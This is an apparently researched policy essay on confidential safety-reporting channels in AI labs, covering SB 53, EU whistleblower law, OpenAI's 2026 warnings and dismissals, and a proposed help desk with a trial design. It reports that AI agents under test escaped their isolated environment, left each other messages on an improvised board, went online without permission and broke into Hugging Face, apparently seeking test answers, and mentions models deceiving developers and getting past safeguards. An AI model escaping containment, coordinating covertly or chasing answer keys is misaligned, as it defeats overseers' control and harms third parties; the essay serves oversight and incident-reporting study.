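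California's *SB 53* separately requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who believes that the lab has failed to do this can report the failure. But the law defines most of these incidents as involving actual death, injury or damage to property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 will therefore collect few close calls, which C3RS was created to collect. The law does exempt incident reports and covered employees' reports from public records requests, so a lab or an employee can file one without expecting it to become public.

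An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the bad treatment, the lab must prove it would have done the same without the report. The state can also fine a lab up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is trivial for a company of that size and far below the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. Commentators disagree about whether an employee who wins could get damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts further litigation over it.

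### Other American laws and the EU

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's general whistleblower law was already broader than California's in two ways that matter to lab staff. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. The danger need not threaten 50 people. A safety tester in New York may therefore have better protection for reporting an ordinary technical concern than one in San Francisco.

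Federal law leaves gaps, especially for people who tell only their employer. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers financial wrongdoing, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, as did three-quarters of those who received awards from the commission's whistleblower programme, so the 90% figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

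Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would create federal protection for AI workers, but Congress has not passed it.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Its list of forbidden retaliation includes negative performance assessments and withheld promotions. Without the reporter's consent, companies may reveal their identity only to staff authorised to handle the report, unless the law requires wider disclosure. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin therefore has a written guarantee on this point that an engineer in San Francisco lacks.

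### Whether the law keeps evaluators out

SB 53 does not require a lab to separate its reporting channel from appraisal. It protects covered employees who report to "a person with authority over" them, which normally includes the manager who writes their review, but it does not provide anyone else for them to talk to. According to AIWI, the law calls for a separate route when a report accuses senior leaders. This keeps the report from the people it accuses, but not from an ordinary line manager. A lab could apparently comply with an anonymous channel run by its head of HR.

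The EU comes closer by requiring an "impartial" person or department to follow up on reports. OpenAI has given this role to Compliance. But an impartial person may still be involved in evaluating employees, since the directive's preamble suggests that an HR officer could do the job in smaller companies. The requirement also covers only the people who handle formal reports, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants advice before deciding whether there is anything to report.

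Both laws nevertheless give labs a reason to separate help from evaluation, because both can put the burden of proof on the employer. If an engineer receives a poor rating four months after reporting a faulty test, the lab may have to prove that the report did not influence the rating. This is much easier if a specialist elsewhere handled the report and the manager never heard about it than if the manager handled it.

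## OpenAI in 2026: warnings, an incident and three dismissals

OpenAI's written policy asks staff to raise safety concerns as part of their normal work. Several did so in the months before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another firm's systems. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. These events show how a lab responded to warnings in practice, although the two sides dispute important facts and have not published the documents that could settle them.

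### What staff noticed before July

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the incident. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the exchange in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). The employees worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing, so the company could not judge how advanced the models were or be sure they were safe. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI took no extra precautions.

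Other staff had complained about monitoring and asked about possible holes in the software OpenAI used for its daily security work. Two employees told the Times that the company either ignored such questions or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes further warning signs from a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. Around the end of May, an internal team had seen agents going onto the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some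 of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

In July, hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the test answers.

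### Why speaking up was not enough

The two employees emailed executives who had the power to act, and did so under their own names, which a protected channel is supposed to make easier. Keeping their emails out of their appraisals would not have changed the reply, which was about the release date. In the earlier model of reporting, the personal risk was low enough for them to speak, but the chance of action turned out to be close to zero.

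It is easy to judge the executives too harshly, because after an accident journalists look for the warnings that came true. A lab that employs people to worry about safety will receive many warnings. OpenAI has not published how many others it received that spring, so outsiders cannot tell whether its executives dismissed an unusually clear warning or one of many. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, because on 27 June the monitoring worked and people chose to continue the test.

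The sighting a month earlier may be more useful to anyone designing a reporting system. Sabin's article does not make clear whether the staff on call in June knew about it. If they did not, an office that collected reports from every team might have connected the two events and treated the second more seriously. A lab could set up such an office without changing who writes appraisals.

Outsiders, who had no appraisals to fear, also struggled to get OpenAI's attention. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron said they had found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI at first objected to their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote mockingly in a shared chat channel about the effort they had gone to. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's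 private chats with ChatGPT. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report made no progress through the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly.

Fear of a manager cannot explain these delays. Wardle's experience also suggests one reason Boeing's employees preferred to take problems to their managers. Someone who knows the right person may get an answer in a day, while the official form waits in a queue.

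OpenAI later acted on staff concerns. In September, after its newest model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, the company paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then the Hugging Face attack had made the danger hard to dismiss, and state officials were investigating. The researchers' concerns may have been better founded this time, or executives may have been more willing to listen after an accident.

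### The October dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. The company did not say what the violations were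 or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that how OpenAI had handled and talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the news site The Information, and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

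Each of them also described a different set of events:

- Korbak said that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they then stood. He said the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said that he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his own managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
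- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she said, and had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed. It praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

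The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may conflict less than they seem to. Talking to METR was his job, but he could still have sent a document in a way the rules forbade. "The way I communicated with METR" and "mishandled sensitive information" could describe the same emails. The disagreement would then be about whether OpenAI had a clear rule at the time, and whether it would have dismissed someone else for breaking it.

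Wang's case is the closest to that of the engineer who has a mistake to admit. If her account is complete, she reported an accidental click almost immediately and lost her job partly because of it, and a promise of immunity for promptly reported mistakes would have covered her. If OpenAI is right that there was a wider pattern, the click may have been a small part of its reason for dismissing her, and no sensible immunity rule would cover someone who repeatedly read or shared material without permission.

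### Two earlier cases

OpenAI had dismissed a more senior person, Ryan Beiermeister, in January. She was vice president of product policy and led the team that writes rules and safeguards for how people use the company's products. According to Futurism, which cited the Wall Street Journal, she had told colleagues that she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. TechSpot reported that the employee had made the accusation himself. Beiermeister called it "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

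In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi described Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal from OpenAI. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He said that OpenAI reprimanded him, looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak of information that was not confidential. He also said the company told him he would have kept his job without the memo. The blogger acknowledged that this is only Aschenbrenner's version.

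Wang wrote that the three "were not the first" whom OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. But people on a safety team raise concerns all the time, so when OpenAI dismisses one of them for any reason, that person will almost always have objected to something beforehand.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. The odds of retaliation against ordinary discipline change as follows when an outsider learns that a dismissed person had raised a concern:

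new odds = old odds × (share of retaliation cases in which the person had raised a concern ÷ share of ordinary dismissals in which the person had).

The first share is 1, since a company can only retaliate against someone who has spoken up. If one in ten ordinary employees has raised a serious concern, the second share is 0.1, and the news makes the odds of retaliation ten times higher. If nine in ten safety researchers have raised one, the second share is 0.9, and the odds rise by only about 11%. These shares are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a product policy chief whose job includes opposing risky features. So outsiders need to know much more than that the person had disagreed with the company.

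### How an unexplained dismissal silences other people

Colleagues of the three had to decide how to behave without knowing which account was true. If OpenAI had told its staff that the three had sent a particular kind of file to outsiders without approval, staff would have learned not to send such files. Without an explanation, a cautious person might avoid anything the three were known to have done, including objecting to a decision, working with METR, or telling an executive about an accidental click. Wang warned her former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why".

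The effect does not depend on OpenAI's true motive. In the earlier numerical example, the engineer expected a benefit of 3 from reporting and counted a damaged career as a loss of 40, so the engineer reports if the perceived chance of that loss is below 0.075. If a colleague's dismissal raises the perceived chance from 0.02 to 0.1, the engineer keeps quiet, even if the colleague had sold secrets to a rival. Similarly, when reporters on the railroads were punished despite thinking they had immunity, their colleagues began to put less detail into their reports.

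According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Whoever made the decision, a safety researcher who heard this story could reasonably become more careful about taking a difficult problem to the head of safety.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to say so little. A precise description of a leak can reveal more of what leaked, and a public accusation can lead to a lawsuit. Silence can also protect the person dismissed. Beiermeister had to deny a specific and damaging allegation in the national press, and the three researchers might not have found that better than a vague one. OpenAI could still publish the rule without discussing the people. In their letter, the three asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

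Nobody knows how many people fell silent. The claim that colleagues were afraid comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and had an interest in showing that OpenAI was wrong to dismiss them. Their former colleagues had been willing to speak up before, and the letter mentions a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. But the people most affected by such a dismissal would also be the least likely to say so in public.

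Any such fear would also make outside scrutiny less useful. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and Korbak and colleagues worried that their dismissal might become an excuse to abandon the plan. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. An assessor with no say over anyone's pay is a good example of organisational separation. But assessors need staff to explain what the documents leave out, and staff who believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will probably explain less.

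### What would distinguish retaliation from ordinary discipline

The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outsiders. If staff who sent it to a customer or a supplier received a warning, while the three researchers lost their jobs, that would count strongly against the company. If OpenAI had dismissed others for the same conduct, including people who had never criticised it, its account would be much more credible. OpenAI could make this comparison from its own disciplinary records, although it would have to allow for how sensitive each document was.

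The timing of the investigation also matters. It would support OpenAI's account if the investigation began with a routine security alert, before the researchers had annoyed anyone, and the researchers' account if it began after a disagreement and moved from one possible offence to another until something fitted. OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, for what they describe as quite different conduct. That fits either account, because a single search for the source of a leak could have turned up several unrelated breaches, or managers could have decided first who should go.

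The written rules that applied when Korbak wrote to METR would help to settle whether the policies were as "clear" as OpenAI says. Any approval he received would also matter. METR presumably has copies of what he sent. Balesni's managers would know whether he checked with them, and OpenAI's IT department should have a record of Wang's requests to remove her access to the executive's email. A neutral investigator could probably establish all this in a few days.

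It would also help to know who made the decision and what reasons they wrote down at the time. A decision by people the researchers had criticised deserves more suspicion than one by people with no stake in the argument. OpenAI's account would be more credible if its written reasons matched what it told each of the three. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, so he has no written explanation to hold the company to.

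Both sides could also be partly right, since OpenAI may have found real breaches that it would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee. The test under California's SB 53 is whether the lab would have done the same without the report. This is a better test than whether the employee broke a rule, because most people who have worked somewhere for a few years have broken some rule about handling information, and a company that wants to remove a critic can often find a genuine offence.

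California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and some of the evidence about the earlier warnings may come out in court. Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of deceiving the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Pusateri said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified.

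Xinhua adds that OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. This gap in public disclosure does not show that staff hid anything from their managers. The total, if accurate, suggests that the company was finding many incidents, though not necessarily because employees took the risk of reporting them.

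The lawsuit could also make written warnings less welcome inside a lab. To show that an accident was foreseeable, a state can point to an employee's emailed warning and an executive's reply. That gives executives a reason to take such emails more seriously, but a nervous company may instead prefer that staff raise their worries in conversation, which leaves no record. An engineer who was later dismissed would then have trouble proving that they had given a warning.

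## Designing and testing a separate channel in an AI lab

The lab in this example is hypothetical, as are its staffing, rules and deadlines. It has 3,000 people, of whom 1,200 work in 120 teams that build, train or test models. It wants engineers to be able to report a fault, including their own part in it, to someone with no influence over their careers.

Railway reporting schemes give a rough idea of the workload. At CIRAS's early rate, the lab would receive about 30 reports a year, and at the lowest rate among the C3RS pilots, about 150. If each report took an engineer three working days, 150 reports would take 450 days, or about two full-time engineers. The lab can easily afford that, so setting the channel's rules will be harder than staffing it.

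### The first conversation

A week after copying an old script and ignoring a warning that the test machine was online, the engineer from the earlier example wants advice before admitting anything.

Employees can get help from an ombuds office, which gives confidential advice off the record. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) sets out the profession's existing standards beside proposed changes. An ombuds should report to the highest level of the organisation and stay outside its normal management structure. The ombuds takes no part in discipline, conducts no formal investigations, keeps no permanent records of confidential information, and normally acts on an employee's problem only with their permission.

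The final draft of the revised standards went to members in June 2026. It allows an ombuds to break confidentiality in four situations: there is an imminent risk of serious harm, the visitor gives permission, the ombuds is defending against a charge of misconduct, or the law requires disclosure (*IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice*, 2026).

An ombuds could help this engineer by asking the lab a hypothetical question, such as whether its immunity would cover someone who had ignored a warning. But the ombuds can't repair the test. Under the standards, an ombuds does not accept formal notice for the organisation, so telling the ombuds does not count as telling the lab. The machine stays online until someone else hears about it, and the engineer may not yet have made a report that the law protects.

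The ombuds' promise of confidentiality has weak points too. The International Ombuds Association's old standards told ombuds to claim a legal privilege, but according to the commentary in its *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022), no jurisdiction supported that privilege, so a court might order an ombuds to testify. The association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026) warns that email, phone logs and swipe-card records may be outside the ombuds' control. It also accepts that another office may write the ombuds' annual evaluation, but advises the ombuds to keep records in case of retaliation.

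The lab therefore also needs a safety help desk, staffed by engineers who can repair a test. Four would be enough to cover absences and let a helper hand a friend's case to a colleague. They could come from the model teams for two years at a time, which would keep their knowledge current. While on the desk, they should take no part in anyone's performance review, because withdrawing only from the reviews of people who had used the desk would reveal who those people were.

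One lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes incident reports through an internal chat platform and has an anonymous channel for reports that someone has broken the rules. Chat is fast and works well for faults that people don't mind admitting. But a chat message normally shows its author's name, and an engineer might reasonably wonder who could search for it later.

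### From the report to the reply

The engineer decides to tell the help desk. The lab then follows this timetable:

| Deadline | Action | What the engineer's manager learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The desk disconnects the machine and checks whether the model reached outside systems | The machine is offline for a safety check |
| 2 working days | The desk tells the manager which results are unreliable and what a new test would require | The fault and the dates affected |
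| 10 working days | An executive outside the team orders a new test or refuses in writing | The decision and the reasons |
| 30 days | The desk tells the engineer the outcome, which the engineer can challenge before a board committee | Nothing more |
| After the next pay review | An outside reviewer checks the engineer's rating and pay | Nothing, unless something looks wrong |

The executive needs authority over the testing schedule. For the last step, the reviewer should ask for many employees' ratings, so that the request does not identify the engineer.

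The manager never receives the engineer's account of ignoring the warning, even though it might have helped the manager set a more realistic deadline. The desk can pass on the lesson once it has several similar cases, or sooner if the engineer agrees.

### What the promise leaves out

The lab grants immunity for honest mistakes and for shortcuts taken under pressure, if the person reports within three working days of realising what happened. Ignoring a warning is a borderline case, but the lab should cover it, because otherwise it won't hear about the deadlines that lead to such shortcuts. The lab can still require someone else to check the person's next few set-ups, as long as the aim is to fix the problem and the checks stay out of the person's performance review.

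Immunity does not cover someone who deliberately disables a safeguard, falsifies results, steals data or lies to an investigator, or who keeps making the same mistake after agreeing to a precaution. A small panel, with one member chosen by staff, decides doubtful cases without knowing the person's name. If the published rule is unclear, the panel decides in the reporter's favour. Disputes over immunity caused much of the damage at Site 4 on the American railroads.

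Confidentiality has two exceptions. If a model is still active in another company's systems, the desk immediately gives the incident team whatever it needs, including the engineer's name if the team has to speak to the engineer. If the law requires the lab to report an incident, the lab reports what the model did and leaves out the engineer's account unless the law requires that too. Before the engineer says anything, the desk explains both exceptions and warns that the lab cannot promise what a court will do.

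### When only eight people could know

Suppose eight people could have known that the machine was online. If the reporter's name is hidden, a manager guessing at random has a 12.5% chance of picking the right person. In the earlier example, the engineer reported only if the chance of career damage was below 7.5%, so hiding the name would not be enough if the manager was sure to punish whoever they picked. If the manager retaliated only half the time, the risk would fall to 6.25% and the engineer would report.

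Managers can usually do better than a random guess. If the engineer had asked about network settings the week before, the manager might think the engineer five times as likely to be the reporter as each of the other seven. The chance of a correct guess would then be 5 ÷ (5 + 7), or 42%, and the engineer would report only if the chance of retaliation after a correct guess was below 18%. In a small team, immunity has to provide most of the protection.

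Giving 40 people access to the machine's settings would cut the chance of a correct random guess to 2.5%, but it would also let any of the 40 leak or change the settings. Technology companies are instead limiting how many people have access to each piece of information. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* says that they increasingly divide up information internally.

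The follow-up to a report can also give the reporter away. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who receives a confidential report and soon afterwards inspects the organisation it concerns. If few people knew the facts, the inspection casts suspicion on them. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to the number of reports about each organisation or team, then inspecting the one with the highest noisy total. A team under inspection can't tell whether a report or the noise led to it.

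A number called δ sets the strength of the protection. Someone who sees every inspection can improve their chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2. With δ at 0.1, that is five percentage points, but one report can then change the chance of any particular inspection by at most ten percentage points. The method works well when one team attracts many more reports than the others, but it would be a bad way to handle a single urgent report about a machine that is still online. It also assumes a trustworthy auditor and does not protect against leaked access logs.

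A simpler method would suit the lab better. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) recommends that any action taken after a report should also be justifiable without it. The desk could inspect 10 machines at random every week. When the engineer reports the faulty script, the desk could check 20 machines that use it and might also find the same fault elsewhere. The engineer's manager would see a broad check of a shared script, though a manager who already suspected the engineer might not be convinced.

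Experimental evidence suggests that deniability makes people more willing to report. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and randomly varied the method. In some groups, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Estimated reporting of threatening behaviour by supervisors rose by 45% from 9.9%, and reporting of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5%. Leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor had no significant effect.

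The researchers asked these workers directly about someone else's behaviour, whereas the engineer has to volunteer a mistake. False complaints also don't help anyone find a faulty machine, but the lab could use the method in a yearly survey to estimate how many people have kept quiet about a safety problem.

### Waiting, pooling and going outside

The lab could protect reporters by holding reports for a month, as NASA does for the railroads. That delay would be reasonable for a complaint about confusing instructions, but for a report about the online machine it would let the danger continue and might let the lab rely on worthless results in deciding to release a model. The desk should let the reporter choose a delay only when waiting puts nobody at risk.

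Pooling means holding a report until someone else makes a similar one. Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, runs an encrypted online safe that works this way. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* gives the example of a report of financial irregularities, which could stay sealed until someone filed a matching report about the same company. Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, told TIME that when a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed information together, the company could not immediately tell who had supplied it. She told GIJN, an investigative journalism network, that 55 employees had used a trial version of the safe in Psst's first year.

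Pooling complaints works badly when only one person knows about a problem. In the Bangladeshi study, teams had about seven workers each. On teams where at least one worker had been threatened, the chance that a second had been was only 17%, and for sexual harassment it was 8%. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases. If only one engineer saw a warning, their report might never be matched, so the lab should pool only complaints about general problems such as unrealistic deadlines.

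An outside body is most useful for taking reports about the help desk or senior executives, because it has less reason to protect them. But its staff may not understand the test, and the lab won't want details of an unreleased model on another organisation's computers. The outside staff could work on the lab's premises under a confidentiality agreement and read sensitive files without copying them. They would then depend on the lab for access, and the lab's swipe-card system might record who visited them. A sensible compromise is to let anyone contact the outside body but keep the help desk as the usual route for technical faults.

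### What technology firms already do

AI labs can borrow from the blameless incident review, a practice many software engineers know. Google's *Postmortem Culture* tells teams to define in advance which events require a review. Common triggers include data loss, an outage above a set threshold, and a monitoring failure that left people to discover the problem themselves. Anyone with a stake in an event can also request a review. The review must identify the causes without accusing a person or team of bad behaviour.

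This is separation of use, since colleagues often know who made the change that caused an outage. A fixed list of triggers also means nobody has to decide whether a colleague's mistake is bad enough to mention. But most of the triggers are events that other people will notice anyway, so the engineer's ignored warning might never trigger a review. Google says that a truly blameless culture has made its systems more reliable, but this is the company's view of its own practice, not the result of a controlled comparison.

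Microsoft has taken almost the opposite approach. GeekWire (2024) reported that after Russian state hackers got into its internal systems and executives' email, the company made security a "core priority" in every employee's review. The August 2024 memo, quoted by Young (2024) in *Microsoft ties employee pay to security after IT outage*, called security work "a key input for managers" when they recommend rewards. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) added that senior leaders' pay now depended partly on security. The report appeared a month after the memo, too soon to show whether the policy worked. It also described a security effort equal to 34,000 full-time engineers, so even a later improvement would be hard to attribute to the reviews.

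Microsoft's policy gives people a reason to do security work that they might otherwise postpone. It could also make them less willing to admit a security mistake, because the manager who hears about it has been told to consider security when recommending rewards. A lab could reward visible work, such as building a tool that detects open connections, while keeping reported mistakes out of reviews. It should not reward a low number of faults, which would encourage the sort of under-reporting that Network Rail's injury targets produced.

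Several writers have proposed aviation-style reporting for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists earlier proposals, including an article by Kris Shrishak on what AI could learn from aviation's handling of near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential aviation scheme as an example of how to encourage reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and create independent investigators. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes coverage of near misses among its criteria for judging AI incident reporting. These proposals mainly concern public systems, and none includes results from a confidential close-call scheme inside a lab.

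### A trial inside the lab

The hypothetical lab could produce such results by opening its help desk to some teams before others, in random order. It would grant the immunity to each team at the same time. The main outcome would be the capture rate, measured against an independent audit.

The auditors would search transcripts and machine settings without knowing which teams had access to the desk. A problem would count as captured if anyone had reported it to the desk, a manager or another official channel before the auditors revealed it. Counting only reports to the desk would make the desk look successful even if people had just switched from telling their managers to telling the desk. The auditors would also have to check managers' messages for reports, because a manager may fix a problem without logging it. Nobody would be allowed to use the audit to judge a person or rank a team.

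Suppose the lab wants to detect a rise in the capture rate from 30% to 45%. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, it needs this many audited problems in each:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

In this formula, a is 0.30, b is 0.45 and m is their average, 0.375. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.34 and 0.57. Squaring their sum and dividing by 0.15² gives a little over 162, which rounds up to 163 problems per group.

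That figure treats every problem as independent, but problems in the same team share a manager and a set of habits. If one team member is afraid to report, the others probably are too, so eight problems from one team provide less information than eight from different teams. With eight audited problems per team and an assumed correlation of 0.05 within teams, the lab has to multiply the sample by

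1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35.

That raises 163 to about 220. Dividing by eight gives 27.5, so each group needs 28 teams. The lab has 120 teams, enough to supply the 56 needed for both groups if the audit finds enough problems. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults, and at a rate of 10%, a team with 80 environments would have about eight flagged.

The correlation is a guess, and the number of teams needed depends heavily on it. If it were 0.20, the multiplier would be 2.4 and each group would need 49 teams. The lab should estimate the correlation from a pilot audit before choosing the trial's size.

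These figures apply to two groups that stay separate throughout. A staggered trial might instead start with no teams using the desk and add 30 every three months until all 120 have it, so that each team provides evidence from before and after it joined. The calculation has to allow for the number of steps, the problems found in each period, and how similar a team's results are from one period to the next. It also has to allow for changes across the whole lab. For example, if the lab dismissed a well-known safety researcher in the sixth month, reporting might fall everywhere. Comparing teams with and without the desk in the same month would avoid blaming the desk for that fall.

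Staggering the rollout gives every team access to the desk eventually, which may make the trial easier to accept. But engineers change teams and talk to colleagues on other teams. If a waiting team hears that others have admitted mistakes safely, it may become more open before its turn, and the trial would then underestimate the desk's effect. Adding a whole department at a time would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent groups to compare.

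The lab should also read the reports during the trial. If many are one line long and arrive just after a manager has discovered a mistake, that would suggest people want the immunity but don't trust the desk with an explanation, as may have happened at Site 4.

Silence from one group is another warning sign, especially if the group is contractors, who have less job security, or senior researchers, who may think the desk is for other people. But a small group can be silent by chance. At five reports a year per 100 people, a group of 60 should send three, and if reports arrive independently, it has about a 5% chance of sending none. At CIRAS's rate of one per 100, the chance is about 55%. The audit can help distinguish chance from reluctance, because a silent group in which it finds a dozen faults had something to report.
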